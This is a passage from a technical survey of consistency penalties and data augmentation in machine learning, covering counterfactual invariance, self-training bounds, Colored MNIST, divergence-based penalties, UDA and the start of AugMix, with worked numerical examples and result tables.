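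The third row also requires the association between Y and Z to be purely spurious, meaning that once Z is known, the part of the input that Z does not affect contains all the useful information about the label.

The first row conditions on the label because even a perfect classifier's output can depend on genre overall. Suppose that 80% of comedies and 20% of horror films in a collection have good ratings. A perfect classifier predicts "good" for 80% of the comedies and 20% of the horror films, but among films with the same rating, its predictions don't depend on genre. A classifier whose output had to be independent of genre overall would predict "good" equally often in both genres, so with equal numbers of each, its accuracy could not exceed 70%.

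The situation is reversed for helpfulness votes. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and half, independently, are about books. Reviews of books are always cheerful, and other reviews are always gloomy. Readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. The output of a classifier that responds only to detail is independent of sentiment overall. But among the helpful reviews, every gloomy one is detailed and only half of the cheerful ones are. A penalty that compared reviews with the same label would therefore penalize this classifier for a dependence that comes only from the way the votes arise.

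*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends these conditions to general causal graphs. One can determine the conditions for a given graph by finding an adjustment set, a group of variables that accounts for the non-causal association between two others. The derivation also drops a technical assumption about Z that Veitch and colleagues needed.

Veitch and colleagues tested the practical consequence by training the language model BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. Their penalties measure how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, either overall or separately for each label. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry irrelevant information about the star rating. The rating causes the text, so the per-label penalty is the correct one. At best, it lowered the share of predictions that changed with the altered words to 1.4%, compared with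 2.8% for the overall penalty. The overall penalty also reduced accuracy much more. In another task where the label causes the text, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

A model can pass the statistical test without being counterfactually invariant. The test compares distributions, so it can miss changes in individual predictions that a penalty on true pairs would detect. Its result can also be misleading if the data lack some values of Z or if an unrecorded variable affects both Z and the input.

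Pairs have another advantage when the causal factors are themselves correlated with the background, as the causal model of Theorem 1 allows. For instance, mountain goats may stand on rock more often than domestic goats, even though both have the label "goat". An invariant classifier may be more confident about one kind than the other, so its output can depend statistically on the background, both overall and within the class. Both statistical penalties would then discourage a good classifier. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is overly conservative in such cases.

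### When invariance is the best choice in a new domain

Veitch and colleagues also connect counterfactual invariance to accuracy under distribution shift. They allow the non-causal association between the label Y and Z to change, but hold fixed the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label. If the label causes the input, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training domain is also the best such predictor in every domain of this kind. If the input causes the label, the result requires the association to be purely spurious. It also requires that Y and Z have no common cause, or that the common cause's effect on the label is added to the input's effect.

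*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies the condition to provenance shift, a change in how labels are distributed across data sources. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases from each of two hospitals. If half of all cases are positive, its accuracy is 85% whichever hospital supplies the positives. A change in the overall share of positives would still change the accuracy.

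These guarantees compare invariant predictors with one another. A non-invariant predictor may do better in every domain, because an invariant predictor cannot use any part of the input that Z affects, even a part that is always useful. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a sensor with a warning lamp. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sensor always reports the label correctly when the lamp is off, and is wrong with probability p when the lamp is on. Environments differ in how the lamp depends on the label.

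When p = 0.1, a classifier can assign the label indicated by the reading a probability of 1 if the lamp is off and 0.9 if it is on. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, is then at most 0.09 in every environment. No combination of reading and lamp has the same relationship with the label in every environment, so the invariant predictor ignores both, always outputs ½ and scores 0.25. Counterfactual invariance to the lamp leads to the same poor predictor, because switching the lamp on can change the reading.

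Veitch and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Under these conditions, the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss. The case for a consistency penalty is therefore strongest when the altered cue, and everything it affects in the input, adds no reliable information about the label.

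### Labels that spread between neighbours

Another argument does not rely on causal factors but needs unlabelled examples from the target domain. A classifier trained on the source domain first labels the target examples, with some mistakes. A new classifier then learns from these pseudolabels, with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on augmented copies. Wei, Shen and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) that, under certain conditions, the new classifier is more accurate than the one that supplied its labels.

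Let B(x) be the set of points within a small distance r of some augmentation of x. Two examples are neighbours if their sets overlap, and N(V) contains all neighbours of the examples in a set V. The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if, within each class i,

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1} whenever P_i(V) ≤ a

With c = 6, for example, any group that makes up 5% of a class has neighbours that make up at least 30% of that class. The argument also needs separation, which means that augmentation rarely reaches an example of another class. Let μ be the share of examples for which it does.

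Suppose the pseudolabels are wrong for 10% of the examples in a class, and the new classifier repeats the mistake on half of those examples, or 5% of the class. If it is perfectly consistent, it must give the same wrong label to all their neighbours within the class. Those neighbours make up at least 30% of the class, and at least 20% of the class are neighbours with correct pseudolabels, which the classifier would contradict. Correcting the mistake would contradict only 5% of the pseudolabels, so training to fit the pseudolabels consistently favours the correction.

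The full theorem assumes that the pseudolabels are wrong for less than a third of every class and that the expansion factor exceeds 3. Its constant c is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the largest error share in any class. The best classifier under Wei and colleagues' objective then satisfies

error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] · (pseudolabel error) + [2c / (c − 1)] · μ

With c = 6, a pseudolabel error of 10% and μ = 0.1%, the bound is 4.2%. At c = 3, the bound would be no lower than the original error, which is why the theorem requires c > 3. Stronger augmentation increases c by creating more neighbours, but it also increases μ if it moves examples across class boundaries.

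Expansion is a property of the whole population, and it generally fails on the training set, where images are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues prove that expansion holds for some artificial distributions. For bell-shaped clusters in many dimensions, a suitable neighbourhood gives an expansion factor of 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class. For realistic images, they used the image generator BigGAN and found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours among the images it could generate. This supports the assumption for BigGAN's images, but real photographs may have gaps between them that the generator fills.

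In the cow classifier example, suppose the pseudolabels are wrong for every cow on a beach, and colour changes never connect these photographs with those of cows on grass. The beach photographs then have no neighbours outside their own group, so the group's expansion factor is 1 and nothing corrects the mistake. Photographs of cows at the sandy edge of a pasture, or pairs with altered backgrounds, might link the two groups.

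*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applies the same expansion assumption to cases where a class consists of different subgroups in the source and the target. Its algorithm spreads labels from a source-trained teacher to the target and improves on the teacher. The paper also extends the theory to use a third, unlabelled dataset to help the transfer. Both theories concern domain adaptation, in which the developer has target examples before deployment, so they do not explain success on a domain absent from training, as on ImageNet-9.

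### A bound on the worst-case error

Wang and colleagues offer a guarantee for a fixed set A of transformations, such as rotations of up to 60 degrees. They define the robust error as the probability that at least one transformation in A makes the model misclassify an example. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error ≤ training error + Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − f(x_i′)‖₁ + φ

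Here f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and x_i′ is the altered copy of x_i on which the correct class gets its lowest probability. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences between the two vectors. The term φ allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of examples n grows. If the bound held and were small enough, it would justify penalising the distance between paired predictions.

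The theorem depends on five assumptions. A1 requires transformations to preserve labels and keep different examples independent, and A4 is shorthand for the usual conditions behind φ. The other three are more contentious.

A2 requires the output for an altered copy to be closer to the output for its original than to the output for any other example. This is unlikely to hold for a good classifier, which assigns similar probabilities to many images of the same class. If the original has a probability of 0.90 for "goat", its copy 0.85 and another goat 0.86, A2 fails although all three predictions are correct. Wang and colleagues' own nearest-neighbour test on rotated CIFAR-10 images also casts doubt on A2, because nearly half of the retrieved neighbours were not copies of the same image even with the penalty.

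A5 requires the worst-case distribution of altered examples to be the same for the training sample as for the whole population. Wang and colleagues admit that this assumption looks very strong, but argue that the success of adversarial training, which trains on worst-case inputs, suggests it is milder in practice. That success is indirect evidence at best, since adversarial training can work even if the two distributions are not exactly equal.

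A6 cannot hold as printed. Let p(x) be the probability of the correct class and p_min(x) its lowest value under any transformation. The assumption has two parts:

- p(x) / p_min(x) ≥ e ≈ 2.72 whenever the worst transformation changes the prediction, and at least 1 otherwise.
- p_min(x) ≥ 1 for every example.

A softmax over two or more classes with finite logits always gives a probability below 1, so the second part fails for every example. In the limiting case p_min(x) = 1, the model would already classify every altered copy correctly with complete certainty, so the theorem would add no information. The first part is also doubtful, because in a two-class problem a fall in probability from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the prediction even though the ratio is only 1.5.

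The proof uses the second part of A6 to limit how fast cross-entropy can change. The slope of −log p has size 1/p, which is at most 1 only if p is at least 1. A natural fix is to assume that p_min(x) is never below some positive number q. The slope is then at most 1/q, and the distance term grows by the same factor, so q = 0.1 would make it ten times as large. The first part of A6 would still have to hold.

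A separate problem is that the theorem sums the distances over pairs without dividing by n. One step equates this sum with the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs, but that distance is usually defined with an average. The inequality still holds, since the sum is at least as large as the average, but the bound becomes almost useless. With 50,000 training images and an average distance of 0.01, the sum is 500, while an error rate can never exceed 1. The average distance would have to be below 0.00002 for the bound to be informative.

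A sounder bound of the same kind follows from the margin, the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. If an original has a margin of at least m, an altered copy can be misclassified only if the two probability vectors differ by at least m. For any m above zero, the robust error on the training sample is therefore at most

(share of originals with margin below m) + (average distance) / m

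where the distance for each example is the largest over all transformations in A, and misclassified originals count as having a margin below m. If 3% of originals have a margin below 0.5 and the average distance is 0.01, the robust error on the sample is at most 5%. A guarantee for new examples needs a further term for sampling error. This bound requires neither A2 nor A6, and it supports the basic idea that confident, correct predictions on originals carry over to copies when the paired outputs are close.

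Both bounds cover only the transformations in A. If A contains only colour changes, a small distance between paired outputs implies nothing about accuracy on images of cows on beaches. Wang and colleagues also give a version for training on just two extreme transformations, such as rotations of 0 and 60 degrees. This version also assumes (A3) that no other two transformations in A produce output distributions further apart. But the penalty pulls the outputs at those two extremes together, so after training the largest difference may be between another pair, such as rotations of 0 and 30 degrees.

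## Why a penalty can do more than adding augmented examples

Augmented training already pushes a model towards treating the two members of a pair alike, so it isn't obvious why a separate penalty should help. With squared loss, a little algebra shows how much agreement augmented training asks for by itself. Let p be the prediction for an original, p′ the prediction for its partner, and m the average of the two. For a shared label y,

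½(y − p)² + ½(y − p′)² = (y − m)² + ¼(p − p′)²

If y = 1, p = 1.2 and p′ = 0.6, both sides equal 0.10, and 0.09 of that comes from the disagreement. Augmented training with squared loss therefore includes a consistency penalty with a fixed weight of ¼. A model can still use the altered part of the input to bring m closer to y if this reduces the error of m by more than it increases the penalty. This can happen because the altered part matches noise in the labels by chance, or because it still predicts the label in the combined data.

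### Linear regression with an exact constraint

Yang and colleagues analyse the effect of label noise in linear regression. Their data has N original examples, each with d input values and a label equal to a weighted sum of those values plus random noise of variance σ². Each original has α augmented versions with the same noisy label. Augmentation preserves meaning, so the true weights give an original and its augmented versions the same weighted sum.

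The analysis compares augmented training with an exact consistency constraint, which corresponds to an infinite penalty weight λ. It measures excess risk, the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the noiseless true values, over the originals and their partners. The argument has three steps:

1. The constraint requires the weights θ to satisfy (x′ − x) · θ = 0 for every pair. Let d_aug be the number of independent directions that the differences x′ − x span. The constraint removes these directions and leaves d − d_aug free dimensions. The true weights satisfy the constraint, so it introduces no bias.
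2. Least squares fits some of the noise with every free dimension, at an expected cost of σ²/N each. The constrained model's expected excess risk is therefore (d − d_aug)σ²/N.
3. Augmented training keeps all d dimensions free. Its expected excess risk is (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug.

The number d′ measures how much noise the model fits through the altered directions. Dong (2023), in *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees*, describes it as the excess variance of augmented training. In matrix form,

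d′ = tr[Mᵀ(P_A − P_S)M] / (1 + α)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and M copies each label to all the partners of its original. P_A projects onto every set of predictions that the linear model can produce for the augmented dataset. P_S projects onto those that the constrained model can produce, which are identical within each group of an original and its partners. The formula requires the augmented dataset to determine all d weights uniquely.

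Yang and colleagues simulated data with d = 30 input values, N = 50 original examples and label noise of σ = 1. Only the first five input values affect the label. Each original has one altered copy, with some of the other values doubled and some reversed in sign. When the alteration changes all 25 irrelevant values, the constrained model's excess risk is (30 − 25)/50 = 0.1. When it changes only 20, the risk is 10/50 = 0.2. Ordinary regression on the 50 originals, measured on those same inputs, has an expected excess risk of 30/50 = 0.6. The simulated risks matched these formulas.

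### When the advantage disappears

Reversing signs and doubling give very different values of d′. Suppose an irrelevant input b has weight w. If the partner contains −b, the input contributes wb to one prediction and −wb to the other. These contributions cancel in the average m, so the input cannot help augmented training fit a label that both examples share. As a result, d′ is zero and the two methods have the same excess risk.

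If the partner contains 2b, the average contribution is 1.5wb, which can fit the noise. Least squares gives d′ = 0.9 for one such input. If all 25 irrelevant inputs in the simulation are doubled, d′ is about 22 and augmented training has an excess risk of about 0.54. The constrained model's excess risk is still 0.1, although both methods receive the same 50 originals and 50 partners.

Sign reversal is a simple case of a more general result. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the reverse of each transformation and every combination of two, as rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees do. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that if a linear model trains with a strictly convex loss on every transformation in a group, and the group acts linearly on the inputs, the best weights are exactly invariant, so adding an invariance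 constraint would not change them. The result rarely applies in practice, because a few random crops or pasted backgrounds don't form a group and neural networks are not linear in their inputs.

The regression theorem covers only the training inputs and their partners, so it concerns in-distribution accuracy. But the noise that augmented training fits can cause larger errors in a new domain. In the doubling example with one irrelevant input and 50 originals, the expected squared weight on that input is about 0.007. This adds about 0.007 to the squared error when the input is its original size, and about 0.7 when it is ten times as large in a new domain. The constrained model gives the input no weight, so its predictions don't change when the input grows. The constraint protects only against changes in directions that the training pairs altered.

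Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to a network with one hidden layer, applying the constraint to that layer's outputs. Up to constants, their error bound is √((d − d_aug)/N) with the constraint, and the larger of that and √(d/((1 + α)N)) for augmented training. With d = 30, d_aug = 25 and one partner per original (α = 1), the bound for augmented training is about 1.7 times as large. The two bounds become equal at five partners. This suggests that the constraint matters most when there are few partners, although comparing upper bounds cannot prove that one method is better.

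They also derive a bound for deep classifiers using the expansion assumption from the theory of pseudolabels. If the classifier is consistent on enough unlabelled examples, the number of labelled examples it needs grows roughly as K log K, where K is the number of classes, and does not grow with the size of the network.

### Alterations that slightly change the label

Few real alterations preserve the label perfectly. For instance, strong colour changes may remove information about a bird's species, so a model that ignores colour completely will make avoidable errors. In such cases, requiring identical predictions on original and altered examples introduces bias, and a finite penalty weight is better.

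For linear regression with ordinary loss on the originals only, Yang and colleagues separate the excess risk into contributions from each altered direction. Let γ be the strength of the alteration in one direction relative to the spread of the original data, and let ϑ² be the size of the true signal there. That direction contributes

(σ²/N) / (1 + λγ)² + ϑ² · (λγ)² / (1 + λγ)²

The first part is variance, the error from fitting noise, and it falls as λ rises. The second is squared bias, the error from suppressing real signal, and it grows with λ. Suppose σ²/N = 0.02, γ = 1 and ϑ² = 0.01:

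| λ | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0044 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0083 | 0.0084 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The best value here is λ = 2. In general, the best λ for a single direction is σ²/(Nγϑ²), so it increases with label noise and decreases with more data or a stronger true signal. With several directions, a single λ must be chosen for all of them.

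Augmented training has no setting equivalent to λ. It gives each augmented example the original's label, although the correct label is slightly different, and the resulting bias remains however many originals there are. With the best λ, the penalised model's excess risk approaches zero as the number of originals grows. However, the best λ also approaches zero, and plain training on unlimited originals would be just as accurate. The penalty is useful when data are scarce enough for the reduction in variance to outweigh the bias.

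Yang and colleagues simulated this case too, again with 30 inputs and 50 original examples. Ten inputs affected the label, and the alteration added random noise to 24 inputs, including four of those ten. With a suitable λ, the penalised model had a lower excess risk than the model from augmented training, and the best λ was 3.2.

### The comparison on CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues then compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the same network, a WideResNet-28-2, on 10,000 labelled images and used RandAugment to generate seven augmented versions of each. Augmented training used the labels of both the originals and the augmented versions. The other method used only the originals' labels and penalised the distance between the predictions for an original and its augmented versions. The results were measured on the standard test set and averaged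 over five runs.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Augmented training | 69.40% |
| Penalty, λ = 0 | 62.82% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 68.63% |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 70.56% |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 70.52% |
| Penalty, λ = 20 | 68.65% |

At λ = 0 the partners have no effect, so that row is the baseline for measuring their benefit. Augmented training recovers most of the benefit, and a well-chosen penalty adds just over one point. Setting λ to 1 or 20 gives lower accuracy than augmented training. Comparing values of λ by test accuracy, as the table does, slightly favours the penalty, although 5 and 10 give nearly the same result.

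A second experiment varied the number of partners, with λ fixed at 10:

| Partners per original | Augmented training | With penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.92% | 70.06% | 2.14 |
| 3 | 69.04% | 70.77% | 1.73 |
| 7 | 69.25% | 70.74% | 1.49 |
| 15 | 69.30% | 70.31% | 1.01 |

The penalty's advantage shrinks as partners are added, which is consistent with the theory. One partner per original with the penalty gave higher accuracy than fifteen without it. This matters when partners are hard to produce, for example when each requires segmentation or an image generator.

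Stronger alterations reversed the ranking. With one random transformation per partner, accuracy was 70.66% with the penalty and 68.56% with added examples alone. With five in succession, the figures were 70.01% and 69.97%, and with ten, 68.95% and 69.66%. Yang and colleagues suggest that so many transformations change the correct label, so the penalty enforces agreement between examples that should be labeled differently. This seems to conflict with their theory, in which the penalty is less affected by imperfect partners, but the theory assumes the best λ for each alteration, and the experiment kept λ at 10. A smaller value might have preserved the penalty's advantage.

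They also added the penalty to FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on confident pseudolabels. With 10,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled images, accuracy rose from 67.74% to 71.24%. With 20,000 unlabelled images, it rose from 70.76% to 74.04%. The combined method also generated extra partners for the labelled images, so these gains may not come from the penalty alone. All of these CIFAR-100 results are for ordinary test images, so they measure only in-distribution accuracy.

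### Averaging predictions

A developer can also obtain agreement without a penalty by averaging the network's outputs over all the altered versions of an input. Lyle and colleagues call this feature averaging. For a group of transformations G, the averaged model is

f°(x) = average of f(gx) over all g in G

If G contains the four right-angle rotations, rotating x by one of them only reorders the terms in the average, so the output stays exactly the same, even without training.

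Averaging a model's outputs never increases the mean loss when the loss is convex in the output. In the squared-loss identity at the start of this section, for example, the averaged model's loss is (y − m)², without the disagreement term. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the result also applies to it. In the earlier example of a goat whose logits of 2 and 0 swap when the background changes from rock to meadow, the mean loss is 1.13. Averaging the logits to 1 and 1 lowers the loss to 0.69, but each class then has a probability of 0.5, so the model still cannot identify the goat.

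Lyle and colleagues conclude that feature averaging is better than augmented training, which is better than plain training. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the same ranking. Part of the argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected error of a randomly drawn model. These bounds depend on the training error and on the divergence between the distribution of models after training and one fixed in advance. Averaging can turn many different models into the same one, which never increases the divergence, so the bound for feature averaging is no higher than the bound for augmented training.

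The bounds give less support for ranking augmented training above plain training, because the practical bound for augmented training is no lower. The case for augmentation comes from a separate result, that averaging the loss over transformations gives a less variable estimate of the true loss. Lyle and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error. Their analysis assumes that the transformations leave the data distribution unchanged, so it concerns in-distribution accuracy.

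Lyle and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST using outputs averaged over a few random rotations. Its loss on individual rotations rose during training, and only the average remained accurate, because the errors on different rotations cancelled out. A consistency penalty would discourage such a solution because it compares the individual predictions. In another experiment, exact averaging over four rotations reduced the training loss but led to overfitting. Lyle and colleagues recommend training with either augmentation or approximate averaging, and averaging the outputs at test time in both cases.

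Averaging predictions over backgrounds at test time would require the developer to segment every new image and paste the object onto several backgrounds. A penalty needs altered copies only during training.

One of their experiments tested fully connected networks outside the training distribution, after training them on handwritten digits augmented with right-angle rotations. As training continued, the networks' predictions varied less across rotations of new digits but more across rotations of clothing images. The networks had learned to treat rotations of a digit alike without learning a general rule about rotation. This experiment used no penalty, but a penalty on pairs of digits would not directly constrain predictions on clothing either. Exact averaging over the rotations makes predictions invariant on both datasets, though not necessarily correct.

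### Colored MNIST: the objective or the fit?

The accuracy gap between the methods is far larger on Colored MNIST than on CIFAR-100, and the Colored MNIST test data come from a different domain than the training data. Huang and colleagues got at most 50% accuracy by training on augmented examples, but about 72%, out of a possible 75%, by penalizing differences in predicted probabilities or in losses.

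They tried two ways of making partners. In random augmentation, each partner is red or green with equal probability. In what they call adversarial augmentation, the partner's colour is flipped with probability 0.1. From these descriptions, we can calculate how often each cue agrees with the label. With random recolouring, for example, colour agrees with the label on 90% of the originals and 50% of the partners, or 70% overall.

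| Training data | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90% | 75% |
| Originals and randomly recoloured partners | 70% | 75% |
| Originals and partners with 10% of colours flipped | 86% | 75% |

With random recolouring, shape is the more reliable cue. An ideal classifier trained on the combined data would still use both cues, since together they predict the label better than either does alone. When shape and colour indicate the same class, that class is correct with probability 0.875. When they conflict, the class indicated by shape is correct with probability 0.56. The ideal classifier would therefore always choose the class indicated by shape and be right on 75% of the test images, whatever their colours.

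The augmented-training objective thus has a solution that would reach the ceiling, but the networks in the experiment didn't learn it. For random recolouring, the low accuracy must come mainly from finite data and imperfect optimisation. The ideal solution leaves little room for error, because the evidence in log-odds is 1.10 from shape and 0.85 from colour. A network that underestimates the evidence from shape by a quarter will follow colour whenever the two conflict. Colour is also much easier to extract from an image than the difference between digits 0–4 and 5–9. If this explanation is right, accuracy under augmented training should rise towards 75% with more data and better optimisation.

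The objective does contribute to the problem in a different way, because using colour lowers the training loss. Colour never changes the ideal classifier's decision, but it does change its confidence. On the training data, the classifier that uses both cues has a cross-entropy of 0.50, compared with 0.56 for one that uses shape alone. If colour agrees with the label on only 10% of test images, the first figure rises to 0.89 and the second stays at 0.56. A penalty on differences in predicted probabilities can give the shape-only classifier the lower training loss. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty at λ = 1 adds about 0.13 to the loss of the classifier that uses both cues and nothing to the loss of the shape-only classifier.

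With 10% of colours flipped, colour still agrees with the label more often than shape does. Without a penalty, even the classifier that best fits the training objective would therefore follow colour when the two conflict, and would fail on the reversed test images. Only a tenth of the pairs differ in colour, but with a large enough λ the penalty on those pairs outweighs the benefit of using colour, and both penalties again reached about 72%.

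Augmented training seemed to do better with adversarial than with random augmentation, which does not fit this analysis, because an ideal learner would do much worse with adversarial augmentation. Either the networks were far from the ideal solution in both cases, or the stated flipping probability does not fully describe the partners.

A regression experiment by Huang and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the training objective can cause the improvement. The model predicts the biological activity of chemical compounds. During training, a misleading binary input shows whether the target is above the training median, but this relationship is reversed at test time. Each original example is paired with an augmented example that has a random value for that input. With squared loss and no added label noise, the root mean square error was 1.97 for plain training, 1.36 for training with augmented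 examples, and 1.23 with a penalty on the difference between the original and augmented losses. A model trained without the misleading input also scored 1.23.

Adding randomly augmented examples only weakens the link between the misleading input and the target in the combined data, so least squares still uses that input, however much data there is. Huang and colleagues prove for a simple linear regression that their penalty does better than only adding augmented examples, even with unlimited data.

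## Matching all probabilities, logits or features

D, the distance measured between the model's two responses, determines which disagreements a penalty can detect. Many methods compare every class's probability, every class's logit or every feature. This suits all-class pairs, whose members contain the same information about every class. But even for these pairs, different measures can give very different values for the same disagreement.

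### Three pairs of logits

Let z and z′ be the logits for an original and its partner, and let p and p′ be the probabilities that the softmax computes from them. Logit matching usually uses the squared distance, and probability matching often uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

squared distance = Σ_k (z_k − z′_k)²

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / p′_k)

Both sums run over the classes. Here are three examples with three classes each:

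| Original logits | Partner logits | Probability of first class | Squared distance | KL(p ‖ p′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.787 and 0.576 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 1) | 0.787 and 0.787 | 3 | 0 |
| (10, 0, 0) | (7, 0, 0) | 0.9999 and 0.9982 | 9 | 0.0015 |

In the top row, both measures reflect the difference. The KL divergence is 0.787 × log(0.787/0.576) + 2 × 0.107 × log(0.107/0.212), or about 0.10.

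In the middle row, every logit rises by 1. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels out, so the probabilities stay the same. The squared distance between the logit vectors is still 3. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each vector's mean before comparing the two.

In the bottom row, the softmax is close to its limit, so a difference of 3 in the logit barely changes the probability, but it may matter in a new domain. Suppose the logits add up evidence from the animal and the background, and the background contributes the difference of 3. In a new photograph, the animal alone might give logits of (0, 2, 0). The same background would raise the first logit to 3 and change the prediction. Logit matching strongly discourages this reliance on the background, while probability matching has little effect on it.

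A single approximation covers all three rows. Let δ_k = z′_k − z_k be the change in each logit, and let δ̄ be the average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities p_k. When the changes are small,

KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ Σ_k p_k (δ_k − δ̄)²

The KL divergence is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes. This variance is zero if all logits change by the same amount, and close to zero if one class has nearly all the probability.

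### The direction of the divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Reversing them changes the top row from 0.10 to 0.11 and the bottom row from 0.0015 to 0.0037. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both predictions with their average, m = (p + p′)/2:

JS(p, p′) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. A single original-augmented pair with very different predictions can therefore dominate the KL penalty for a whole batch, but not the JS penalty.

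The gradient matters as much as the value, because it determines how training changes the network. Define the push on a logit as minus the derivative of the penalty, so that a positive push raises the logit. For KL(p ‖ p′), the pushes are

- on the partner's logit z′_k: p_k − p′_k
- on the original's logit z_k: p_k [KL(p ‖ p′) − log(p_k / p′_k)]

Reversing the arguments exchanges the two roles. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original but only 0.001 on the partner. The pushes on the correct class's logit are as follows:

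| Penalty | Value | Push on the original | Push on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ p′) | 5.89 | −0.82 | +0.90 |
| KL(p′ ‖ p) | 2.29 | −0.90 | +0.009 |
| JS(p, p′) | 0.52 | −0.11 | +0.003 |

All three penalties lower the probability of the correct class on the original, but only KL(p ‖ p′) also does much to correct the partner. In the other two, the gradient on the partner is multiplied by the partner's probability of 0.001, which makes it close to zero. The ordinary loss on a labelled partner would correct it, but some methods compute that loss only on originals.

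### Fixed targets

A developer can prevent the penalty from worsening the original's prediction by treating that prediction as a constant, which is called a stop-gradient. The penalty still uses the values in p, but training does not adjust the network through them. In the table's first row, the push on the original becomes zero and the push of +0.90 on the partner remains.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, use this device in a method known as UDA. Their objective is the ordinary loss on labelled examples plus

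λ · CE(p̃, p′) = −λ Σ_k p̃_k log p′_k

averaged over unlabelled examples and their partners. Here p̃ is the prediction for the original from a fixed copy of the current network. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target. Since the target is fixed, its entropy is a constant, and the cross-entropy and KL(p̃ ‖ p′) have the same gradient.

*AlphaMatch* (2020) reports that UDA and related methods stop the gradient through the clean example because this works better in practice. It suggests that information then passes only from the clean example to the altered one, which disturbs the supervised objective less, but notes that a complete theoretical explanation was still lacking. Stopping the gradient does harm when the model is right on the altered example and wrong on the clean one, because the penalty then trains it to make the same mistake on both. A label on the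 clean example would counteract this, but UDA applies the penalty to unlabelled examples.

UDA therefore ignores any unlabelled example on which the model is unsure. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number images, the largest probability in p̃ must exceed 0.8. On ImageNet, the threshold is 0.5. Xie and colleagues also sharpen the target, which means dividing the logits by a temperature τ below 1 before applying the softmax:

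p̃_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The sharpening temperature τ is 0.4 for all three image datasets. An original example with logits (2, 0, 0) has a largest probability of 0.787, so it fails the CIFAR-10 threshold but would pass the ImageNet threshold. Sharpening divides its logits by τ to give (5, 0, 0), which raises the target probability to 0.987.

With a sharpened target, the loss rewards confidence as well as agreement. If the partner's logits are also (2, 0, 0), the two predictions agree perfectly, but the penalty still pushes the partner's first logit up by 0.987 − 0.787 = 0.20. Rewarding confidence helps if every image has one clear label. If an image is ambiguous and the correct probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, sharpening replaces them with 0.73 and 0.27. On such images, sharpening moves the model away from the correct probabilities, which the theorem about causally invariant models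 requires.

It is uncertain how much sharpening contributes. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) tried UDA without sharpening, got better results on held-out data than an earlier paper had reported, and left sharpening out of its main experiments. The two sets of results come from separate experiments, so other differences in training may explain the improvement.

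UDA's main results concern scarce labels. With 250 labelled images, its error rate was 5.43% on CIFAR-10 and 2.72% on SVHN. With labels for 10% of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78%. With all of ImageNet's labels and 1.3 million extra unlabelled images, the gain was much smaller, from 78.43% to 79.05%.

Xie and colleagues attribute much of UDA's success to better augmented examples. Earlier methods added simple noise, whereas UDA uses RandAugment for images and back-translation for text. In back-translation, one model translates an English sentence into French and another translates it back, which usually yields a paraphrase. For topic classification, where a paraphrase might lose a crucial keyword, UDA instead replaces only uninformative words. On IMDb film reviews, UDA reached an error rate of 4.20% with 20 labelled reviews.

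*Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) adapts the penalty to tasks that label every word. It computes the KL divergence between the two predictions for each word and averages it over the words in the sentence.

### AugMix

UDA was designed for scarce labels, but AugMix addresses distribution shift directly. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted image classifiers to withstand corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, that never appear in training. Long chains of transformations produce varied images but can make them unrecognisable. AugMix therefore applies several short chains and blends the results with the original image:

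1. Draw three random mixing weights that sum to 1.
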